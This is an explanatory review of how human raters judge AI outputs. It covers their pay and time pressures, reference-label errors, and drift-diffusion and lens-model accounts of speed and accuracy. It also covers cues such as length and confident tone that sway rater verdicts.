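# How people judge AI outputs quickly, and how label errors limit what feedback can teach them

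## Who judges AI outputs and what they are asked to decide

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people read what an AI model wrote and record a judgement, such as which of two answers is better or whether a reply would help someone do harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these judgements to train and measure their models. A rater is anyone who makes these judgements, paid or unpaid, and a verdict is the decision a rater records on one item.

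Raters usually have minutes to judge each item, and some of their verdicts are wrong. To find out how many, researchers and employers compare the verdicts with reference labels (often called gold labels), which are answers other people settled on earlier. But some reference labels are also wrong, so a rater can lose marks for a correct verdict and, if told the result, may learn the wrong lesson. The remaining questions are how well people judge AI outputs and how much feedback from imperfect labels can improve their judgement.

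### The people

Crowd workers take short tasks from different clients through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their pay and screening vary. Mechanical Turk workers in *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long video, earned $8.23 an hour on average. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three Prolific workers did all the rating for about $18 an hour. The researchers had picked them in a pilot for the quality and consistency of their work.

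AI companies also hire raters through contractors, where crowd workers and experts are harder to tell apart. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the contractor GlobalLogic hired thousands of raters in the United States to work on Google's AI, at $16 to $21 an hour. Some were "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a doctorate. Slashdot, citing a WIRED report, describes them as typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields.

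Judging specialist work requires experts, whose time is expensive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience assess AI-written legal documents. The team valued the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, though 11 of the 51 gave their time through their firms' pro bono programmes.

Users also judge AI outputs. On Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena's 2025 post *two year celebration* reports a total of more than 3 million votes.

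Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a weapon. They often decide for themselves whether an attempt worked, which means judging an output they worked hard to provoke.

### The four tasks

In a pairwise choice, the rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some forms allow a tie, but *PlaylistEval* required raters to choose A or B. It underlined the differences between the two answers, and workers' median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately hard query. Raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% more, probably because raters spend most of their time reading and comparing the two texts.

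A rater who scores a single response on a scale has to decide what a 50 or a 70 means without another response to compare it with. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset with scores from 1 to 100, for raters who had scored the same exchange more than once. One rater had given a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. People may not have a stable opinion of a reply like that.

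A rubric is a list of written criteria that breaks the judgement into parts. The lawyers' rubrics gave points for structure, style and substance and deducted them for invented facts or irrelevant material. Yang and colleagues prompted a model to write each document at three levels of quality, so they could compare how often rubrics and pairwise choice favoured the version meant to be better. Choosing between two documents took a median of 1.92 minutes, and the version meant to be better was chosen 66.9% of the time. Scoring one document against the rubric took 4.73 minutes, and the version meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half.

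Length may explain part of that result, because the better versions were also longer. After a follow-up that reversed the lengths, the team estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length, though length may itself be part of quality in legal work. The 1.92 minutes may also understate the time needed to judge a new pair, because each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three pairings and had less new reading to do for the later choices. Unlike a simple choice, a rubric leaves a record of why one document scored higher.

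Some rating forms ask later questions that depend on earlier answers. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) showed raters a short story and an AI model's feedback on it. The raters first said whether the model's text was feedback at all, then whether it praised the story or suggested changes. If it suggested changes, they said whether following them would improve the story.

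In harm judgements, people decide whether a prompt or response is dangerous, or rate how dangerous it is on a scale. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, used such judgements to evaluate two guardrail classifiers, programs that screen a chatbot's traffic for unsafe content. Wording can greatly affect these judgements. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language.

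Employers set the time limits for many paid raters. One rater at GlobalLogic told the Guardian that her limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in a passage reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Raters of Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. These are workers' accounts of the worst cases and do not show the average time allowed.

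### One item from screen to dataset

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by a team from Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, examines whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Each participant, recruited on Prolific at $14 an hour, pulled 100 recent queries and a personal profile from their own ChatGPT account. For each query, one of three models wrote two responses, one with access to nine of the participant's stored memories and one without. Before anyone read the responses, another model ranked the 100 pairs and kept the 15 in which the memories had made the most difference.

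The participant saw the query with responses A and B side by side, chose one of five options from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note. The task took roughly half an hour, which leaves at most about two minutes for each of the 15 pairs.

The team collected 972 verdicts in this way. It discarded 151 for incomplete responses, failed attention checks or abnormal-looking answers, and kept 821 from 87 people, consisting of 673 preferences and 148 ties. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again. They chose the same side for 73.9% of the pairs where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had said "slightly better". With so few people, the gap could be due to chance. The team still dropped the slight preferences, and 291 pairs, about 30% of the original verdicts, remained for training and testing its model.

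### What the verdicts are for

Developers use human verdicts to train reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the developer then tunes the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. The usual formula is $P(a \succ b) = \sigma(R(a) - R(b))$, where $R$ is the score of a response and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Arena uses verdicts to rank models. It fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of the same family, to its users' votes and, according to its *FAQ*, counts only votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. Researchers also use verdicts to check automated judges, which are language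 models that rate the outputs of other models. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, people marked about 20% of a user's personal attributes as relevant to a given prompt, while the AI judges marked 40 to 60%.

Much training no longer uses a human rater for each example. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, and in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers still depend on human feedback where people disagree about the right answer, as in safety training and personalisation, and that AI judges inherit the flaws of the human data behind them. The lawyers' documents also need human judgement, because no program can check whether a brief is persuasive. Kraus and Kroll add tasks such as detecting toxic language, where a model's decision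 is of little use unless the people it affects agree with it.

The weight that companies give to human verdicts is harder to establish. Futurism reports that Google told the Guardian its raters' work helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". The documents that WIRED saw suggest that GlobalLogic was using ratings to train an automatic rater. Both can be true if human ratings affect the models only through the automatic rater. LMArena claims that its users' votes have changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells evaluations to those laboratories.

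### The feedback loop

Raters can learn from their own verdicts, at least in principle. After a rater judges an item, someone compares the verdict with a reference label and tells the rater the result, which may change the rater's next verdict. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds of this sort before the real rating begins, with the researcher available to answer questions and give feedback.

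Many projects don't tell people whether their judgments were right. In *PlaylistEval*, one item in ten was a trivial question with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded every rating from any worker who got one wrong. This removes careless workers but doesn't teach anyone to judge better. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so users learn which model wrote the winning answer but not whether it deserved to win. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes collecting training data from ordinary chatbot users, points out that preferences often have no true label.

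Researchers can get around this by building the answer into the item. Yang and colleagues used three levels of quality, and Rashkin and colleagues deleted or swapped sentences in coherent stories. Otherwise, the reference label is another person's judgement. If that person was wrong, a rater who judged correctly is told they made a mistake (a false correction).

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, treated judging as a skill worth studying. They considered debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. They suspected that above some threshold of judging ability, debate would expose errors the judge could never have found alone, and that below it, debate would amplify the judge's biases. They called this an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. They thought it might be possible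 to find or train "superjudges", because forecasting research had found that some amateurs beat professionals for years and that a short training in probability still improved forecasts one to two years later.

They also recognized that measuring a judge's skill requires questions with known answers, while debate is meant for questions without them. Their solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, then test whether the skill carries over to harder ones.

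### Accuracy, agreement, consistency and calibration

A rater's verdicts can be compared with the truth, with reference labels, or with another rater's verdicts, and the results can differ. Suppose Ana marks ten factual answers as correct or incorrect and is right about eight. Her accuracy, the share of her verdicts that match the truth, is 80%. The reference labels contain one mistake, on an answer she judged correctly, so only seven of her verdicts match the labels. Her agreement with the reference is therefore 70%, and that is the only figure her employer can see. A second rater who makes the same two errors and no others agrees with Ana on all ten answers, although both are only 80% accurate.

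A week later Ana judges the ten answers again and repeats nine of her verdicts, which makes her consistency 90%. She had said each time that she was 90% sure. Calibration is the match between a rater's stated confidence and how often the rater is right. Ana was right 80% of the time, so she is overconfident by ten points.

Raters can be consistent with themselves yet disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they scored a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no score moved by more than one point. They also gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 judgements, a sign that they were paying attention. Yet they agreed only weakly with one another on similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329, where 1 is perfect agreement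 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A plausible explanation is that each rater consistently applied their own standard.

High agreement among judges does not prove that their judgments are right. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing the same AI-generated research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, and two AI judges did so 82% of the time. The AI judges may have been better, or they may have shared a bias, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. That makes their ratings a consistent standard for testing AI judges, but the ratings could still be wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to get their raters to agree on how violent television programmes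 were. The raters did agree, but their ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

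## How a rater reaches a verdict in seconds or minutes

People who compare the same two responses twice do not always pick the same winner. Psychologists often explain these reversals with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978 as part of a theory of memory. The model assumes that a person choosing between two options gradually accumulates noisy evidence. It also accounts for how long the choice takes and why people make more mistakes when they hurry.

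### How evidence becomes a choice

Suppose a rater compares responses A and B with no initial preference. As she reads and thinks, she keeps a running total of the evidence. A clear explanation in A raises the total, and a mistake in A lowers it. The evidence is noisy because she may misread a sentence or give one phrase too much weight. When the total reaches an upper threshold, $b$, she chooses A. If it falls to the lower threshold, $-b$, she chooses B.

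The drift, $v$, is the average speed at which the total moves. If A is much better, the drift is large and the total soon reaches the upper threshold. If the two responses are about equally good, the drift is close to zero and the total wanders until it reaches one of the thresholds by chance. The drift depends largely on the pair, while the threshold reflects the rater's caution. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes people with a higher threshold as more conservative. They need more evidence, take longer and choose more consistently.

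If the noise has a standard size (one unit) and the rater starts without bias, two short formulas follow:

$$P(\text{better response}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2vb}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(vb)$$

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Time is in arbitrary units, which researchers convert to seconds by fitting the model to real decisions.

For a pair with a drift of 1, a rater with a threshold of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If she lowers her threshold to 0.5, her accuracy falls to 73% and her mean time to 0.23 units, so she takes about 70% less time but makes more than twice as many mistakes. If she raises her threshold to 2, her accuracy rises to 98% and her mean time to 1.93 units. This is the speed–accuracy trade-off, and each further gain in accuracy takes more time than the last.

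Raters have reasons to keep the threshold for a decision low. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) mention one interpretation in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, in which people keep learning about the options until learning more is no longer worth the time. An extra minute is harder to justify for a rater who earns a fixed fee per item or whose employer has just halved the time limit.

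Extra time only helps a rater if the evidence points the right way. It does when she is judging which response she likes more, because the better response is then the one she values more. But when she is judging which response is true, a fluent falsehood can give her a drift towards the wrong answer. With a drift of −1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers her accuracy from 27% to 12%. Thinking longer about the same evidence makes her less accurate, so she needs new evidence, for instance from looking up a source.

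### The link to reward models

The drift-diffusion model's choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. A reward model gives A a probability of $\sigma(R(A)-R(B))$ of beating B, and the drift-diffusion model gives it $\sigma(2bv)$. If the drift $v$ is the difference between A's and B's values to the rater, the two formulas match, with the reward scores equal to those values multiplied by $2b$. A developer who fits Bradley-Terry to a set of choices is therefore already using the part of the drift-diffusion model that predicts choices, but ignoring the part that predicts response times.

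From choices alone, we can estimate only the product of drift and threshold. A hasty rater with a strong preference (drift $v=2$, threshold $b=0.5$) and a cautious rater with a weaker one ($v=1$, $b=1$) both pick their favourite 88% of the time. But their mean decision times are 0.19 and 0.76 units, so we can tell them apart by timing their choices.

If each choice of A scores +1 and each choice of B scores −1, the average score divided by the mean decision time is $v/b$, the strength of the preference relative to the rater's caution. This calculation is most useful when raters nearly always make the same choice each time they judge a pair. At a threshold of 1, a drift of 2 produces the favoured choice 98.2% of the time and a drift of 3 produces it 99.8% of the time, a difference that would take hundreds of verdicts to detect. The mean decision times, 0.48 and 0.33 units, are much easier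 to distinguish.

### Response time as a sign of strong preference

If quick choices reveal strong preferences, developers could learn more from each verdict by also using the time it took, which a rating page can record automatically. Li and colleagues tested this idea with a procedure for finding the best option within a fixed time, in which a person compares pairs of options. In simulations built on three real datasets, the procedure made fewer errors with choices and times than with choices alone. The times helped when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

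Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis applied the same arithmetic to reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025). They designed a training objective in which small errors in the estimated response time have little effect on the reward. If they had simply plugged the estimated average time for each pair into the formula, any error in it would have passed directly into the reward. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than using choices alone.

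Sawarni and colleagues used real images but simulated the raters. They took the scores of an existing model, PickScore, as the true preferences and generated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model. Their experiment therefore measures how much response times would help if raters behaved exactly as that model assumes, but it can't show whether real raters do.

Echenique and colleagues instead wanted to use response times to find the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose nine raters slightly prefer A, with a drift of 0.3, and one strongly prefers B, with a drift of 5 in the other direction. If all ten have a threshold of 1, A wins about 58% of the votes, although B has the higher average value. The rater who prefers B decides about five times as fast as the others, and only her speed shows how much stronger her preference is.

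The researchers tested their method on real response times from 13,793 decisions, in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then tried to recover that average from anonymous, pooled decisions. With response times, the estimate reached a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was small, because choices alone had almost reached the maximum, and the task involved far less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

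*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real response times from people judging AI outputs. The method sorts one rater's verdicts on pairs of similar length from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the verdict was faster. It uses only the order of times within each rater's verdicts, so it never compares a slow reader with a quick one. On simulated choices and times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61–83% as much data.

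The advantage disappeared with real response times. The team trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of AI responses, with four people judging each pair. They then tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether a reward model prefers the right response. The model trained on choices alone scored 52.6. Adding real response times lowered the score to 47.2, slightly below the 47.7 reached when random rankings replaced the times. On held-out MultiPref pairs, adding real times did beat choices alone, by 72.4% to 70.9%, but random rankings reached 72.2%, so most of the improvement came from the training method rather than the times.

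When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, the RewardBench 2 score rose to 55.6. The method can therefore work with a good signal, and the weak point is probably the recorded times. In MultiPref, these included the time raters spent stating how strong their preference was, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justifying their answers. The team suggests trying again with a simpler form.

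### What the clock also measures

Even on a simple form, the recorded time includes reading. The drift-diffusion model accounts for this with non-decision time, a separate period in which a person takes in the options before weighing them. Li and colleagues assumed that this period is the same for every choice a person makes. Sawarni and colleagues point out that researchers often make this assumption for images, but that with language the period may depend on the text. When a rater compares two long responses, reading can easily take up most of the recorded time. The rater also forms an opinion while reading, so there is no clear point where reading ends and deciding begins.

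De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured how raters spent their time within each comparison. They blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, and logged where the mouse was and for how long. Three hundred people from Prolific compared ten pairs each, for $3. Some pilot participants complained that the method slowed them down, so the times are probably longer than in ordinary rating.

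The raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but often skipped them near the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (about 22) than in the one they chose (about 16). Many seem to have decided before they finished reading, much as raters in the model stop once they reach a threshold. But in 54% of trials they went back to a part they had already left, and most of those who did so finished on the response they then chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check. If so, it adds time after the rater has decided, which can make a strong preference look like a weak one.

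Longer responses take longer to judge. For a typical MultiPref rater, the correlation between length and time was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between time and agreement among the four raters was only −0.08, so quicker verdicts went with slightly more agreement. This link weakened to −0.05 when only pairs of similar length were compared, although that comparison should have made it clearer. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that raters also agreed slightly less about longer texts, so correcting for length removed part of the signal.

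Raters also take breaks, answer the door and look at other tabs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* leaves out extreme times to reduce the influence of such interruptions. This removes a lunch break but not half a minute spent reading a message, which looks the same as half a minute of hard thought.

People differ in how fast they read and how cautious they are. To account for this, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked each rater's times separately. Echenique and colleagues designed their method for anonymous data, so they assumed that everyone shares one threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. A tired rater may settle for less evidence late in a shift than in the morning.

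### Giving people more time

A more direct way to study speed is to ask people for a quick answer and then let them think longer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organisation Ought, did this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They wanted to know whether fast judgements could replace slow ones, which are more expensive to collect, when training an AI system.

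People judged claims in two tasks. In the estimation task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it and then another 180. In the political task, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as the reference labels. Here they could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Each answer was a probability from 0 to 1.

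Many people began near 50% and became more confident, in one direction or the other, with more time. Those who were confident at the start were less likely to change their answers. The slow answers were more accurate on average, but the difference was smaller than the team had hoped.

The team then tested how well algorithms could predict a person's slow answer. On the estimation task, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098 with all the training data. When the team hid about 97% of the slow answers, leaving mostly fast ones, the error rose to 0.112. Guessing 50% every time would have produced an error of 0.138, so the algorithm could still learn a good part of what it had learned from the full data. On the political task, the error was 0.123 even with all the data, not far below the 0.137 from guessing, and hiding the slow answers raised it only to 0.127.

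Evans and colleagues warned that their dataset had serious limitations. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled, which left the algorithms little to learn about individuals. People could also finish early, so some of the "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. Each person revised an earlier answer instead of starting afresh, which may have kept the later answers close to the first.

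More time should matter most for flaws that raters can find only by checking, as in their example of a video lecture. A viewer can tell at once that a lecture is inaudible or off-topic, but may need hours of checking to discover that it is full of errors. Similarly, a rater can reject a chatbot's irrelevant answer in seconds, but an invented citation looks fine until someone searches for it.

### Whether fast verdicts are worse

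In the drift-diffusion model, quick verdicts are as likely to be right as slow ones if the pair and the rater's caution stay the same, so speed alone does not show that a verdict was careless. Echenique and colleagues note that the choice and the time are statistically independent under these conditions. Speed and accuracy are related only because pairs differ in difficulty, which tends to make quick verdicts more accurate, and raters differ in caution, which tends to make them less accurate.

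The formulas give the following accuracy and mean decision time for two imaginary raters:

| | Easy pair ($v=3$) | Medium pair ($v=1$) | Hard pair ($v=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rater ($b=1$) | 99.8%, 0.33 units | 88%, 0.76 units | 55%, 1.00 units |
| Hasty rater ($b=0.5$) | 95%, 0.15 units | 73%, 0.23 units | 52%, 0.25 units |

The cautious rater is most accurate when she is fastest, because those are the easy pairs. But on any given pair, the hasty rater is faster and less accurate than she is. An employer therefore can't tell from speed alone whether a verdict is reliable. The cautious rater takes 0.33 units of time on an easy pair and the hasty rater takes 0.25 on a hard one, but the first verdict is almost certainly right and the second is right only about half the time.

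Evidence from real raters fits the idea that slow verdicts often come from hard pairs. De Langis and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs. Raters who disagreed had read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, a sign of indecision. Both groups had read about the same share of the words, so skimming did not seem to cause the disagreement.

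But rereading was more common among raters who agreed, so some kinds of extra effort may improve a verdict. The comparison also did not hold the pair constant, so difficult pairs may have caused both the slow reading and the disagreement. The study had no right answers to check against, so it measured agreement rather than accuracy. It also provides little evidence about careless raters, because the team had removed trials in which someone read less than 10% of the words.

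Weak preferences should also be less stable, because a small drift leaves more to chance. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side 68.0% of the time overall. The model would give that rate if all the pairs were equally hard, nobody's preferences had changed, and each verdict had an 80% chance of matching the rater's real preference.

There is some evidence that careless speed is a problem too. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared times across all raters without allowing for individual differences, their reward model did worse on held-out MultiPref pairs than it did with random rankings. One explanation they offer is that some consistently fast raters gave poor verdicts, which the method wrongly treated as strong preferences. Evans and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because the same people answered the same questions more accurately when they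 had more time. Cutting a judgement short makes it worse, at least when the person could have used the time to calculate or look something up.

To find careless raters, an employer should compare people on the same items and see whether they slow down on harder ones. In the table, the cautious rater takes three times as long on the hard pair as on the easy one, while the hasty rater takes only about 1.7 times as long. Someone who clicks at random would not slow down. With real responses, reading time would blur these differences, so the employer would also need some items with known answers to confirm that the fast rater is getting them wrong.

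## Which features of a response sway the verdict

Raters rarely have time to check everything in a response, so they judge it partly by features they can see at once, such as its length, tone and layout. A cue is a feature from which a rater infers quality. Psychologists study this kind of inference with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work. A rater who relies on cues can still judge well if the cues predict quality and she gives each one the right weight every time.

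### The lens model

Suppose a rater scores 200 answers for accuracy, and researchers know how accurate each one is. For each answer, they record cues such as its word count, the number of sources it cites and how confident it sounds. They then use these cues to fit two formulas, one that predicts an answer's true accuracy and one that predicts the rater's score. Comparing the formulas' weights shows which cues the rater trusts too much or too little.

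The short form of the lens equation is:

$$\text{achievement} = G \cdot R_e \cdot R_s$$

Achievement is the correlation between the rater's scores and the true accuracy. $R_e$ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the true accuracy, so it measures how well the cues can predict accuracy. $R_s$ is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the rater's scores, so it measures how consistently she applies her own weights. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when her weights match the correct ones.

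With $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.8$ and $R_s = 0.85$, achievement is only 0.61, although each of the three figures is fairly high. If the rater became perfectly steady, achievement would rise to 0.72. If she corrected her weights but remained unsteady, it would rise to 0.68. With both improvements it would reach 0.8, the most that the information in the cues allows. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, illustrate this limit with a coin flip, which nobody can become an expert at guessing because no cue predicts the result.

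A small error in the weights does only modest damage. Suppose source quality predicts accuracy, while a confident tone predicts nothing and is unrelated to source quality. A rater who gives tone half as much weight as sources has a $G$ of 0.89. If she weights them equally, $G$ falls to 0.71 and her achievement, with the other figures unchanged, falls to 0.48.

The full equation has a second term, which the short form omits:

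$$C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the rater notices an invented date that the researchers did not record as a cue. In the example above, a $C$ of 0.3 would raise achievement from 0.61 to 0.71. A rater with a low $R_s$ may therefore be using good evidence that the formulas omit, rather than being careless. All these figures depend on the researchers being right about the true accuracy.

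Skilled judges often do well by ignoring cues. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from both. The lists were accurate, but only some of the signs mattered for the diagnosis. Trainees made better diagnoses when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, probably because they already knew where to look.

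### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether a longer explanation makes people more likely to believe an answer. Their 301 participants, recruited on Prolific, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the second of two experiments, the researchers had the models write long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and short ones, with a median of 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

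People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

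The long explanations also contained more reasons, so people may have responded to those rather than to the length. The participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A physicist reading a long explanation of a physics problem might use the extra text to find a mistake.

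Length also seemed to influence the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who did know their subject. But length does not dominate every kind of rating. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had people on Mechanical Turk question chatbots about topics they had chosen from a list, then say which of two responses they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. If most people had picked the longer response, a reward model should have learned to do the same. But the dataset had only 695 comparisons, which may have been too few to reveal a weaker effect of length.

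### Confident tone and fluent language

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. People gave the highest probabilities to answers that began "I am sure", lower ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the lowest to "I am not sure". This would make sense if models sounded sure only when they were likely to be right.

The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They scored higher in cases where the wording happened to match the internal confidence, which suggests the gap was at least partly due to explanations that didn't convey the models' uncertainty.

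*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious way, then asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Since the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

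The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, and they may have read assertive responses with extra suspicion.

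The researchers tested complex language in the same way, expecting technical vocabulary to make a response seem more trustworthy. It made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers reported, but according to the researchers' labels, the complex responses contained fewer. The crowd workers could have judged accuracy better by giving more weight to complexity and less to tone, which had misled them.

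Basic fluency has become less useful for choosing between responses. Fewer than 1% of the outputs in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment had spelling or grammar mistakes, so such mistakes could hardly explain why one response scored higher than another. Good prose may still make people trust all the responses more, but comparing two fluent responses can't show whether it does.

### First impressions and layout

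A poor first impression can affect judgements of unrelated qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response more likely to contradict itself. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether a response is good and then rate its details to match that impression.

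Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 people and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. With long responses, they spent more of their time near the beginning and moved through the text more slowly. But people differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the response at all.

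People also read the same text differently depending on which side of the screen it was on. When it was on the right, they concentrated on the opening words. When it was on the left, they read it faster and looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so the exact gaze positions are uncertain, but the pattern is a good reason to randomize which side each response appears on, since a response could otherwise gain from its placement.

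Adding gaze and mouse data raised the accuracy of preference predictions from 55% to 64%. This experiment can't show whether people read more of a response because they like it or like it because they have read more of it.

There is less evidence about formatting. Chang and colleagues randomly instructed some models to use bullet points, but knowing which responses were written under that instruction did not improve the predictions. These users therefore probably had no strong general preference for bullet points. Headings, bold type or tables could still have an effect, as could bullet points in other tasks.

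### Expectations about the model

Raters may also judge a response by what they have heard about the model. To test this, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page introducing the model, but for two-thirds of them it described a better or worse model from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

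Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, both groups' views had become more realistic, but the gap between them had not fully closed. How much people's opinions changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations and whether they felt more capable of working with it. The quality of what they had made did not predict the change.

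Expectations also affected how people worked. On the acronym task, people who expected a better model sent more messages, and shorter ones. Their final acronyms were about twice as close to the model's wording as those of people who expected a worse model, which suggests that they edited its suggestions less.

The better models led to better work, while the descriptions had no clear effect on quality. The second result is less certain because noise in the scores could have hidden an effect. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another.

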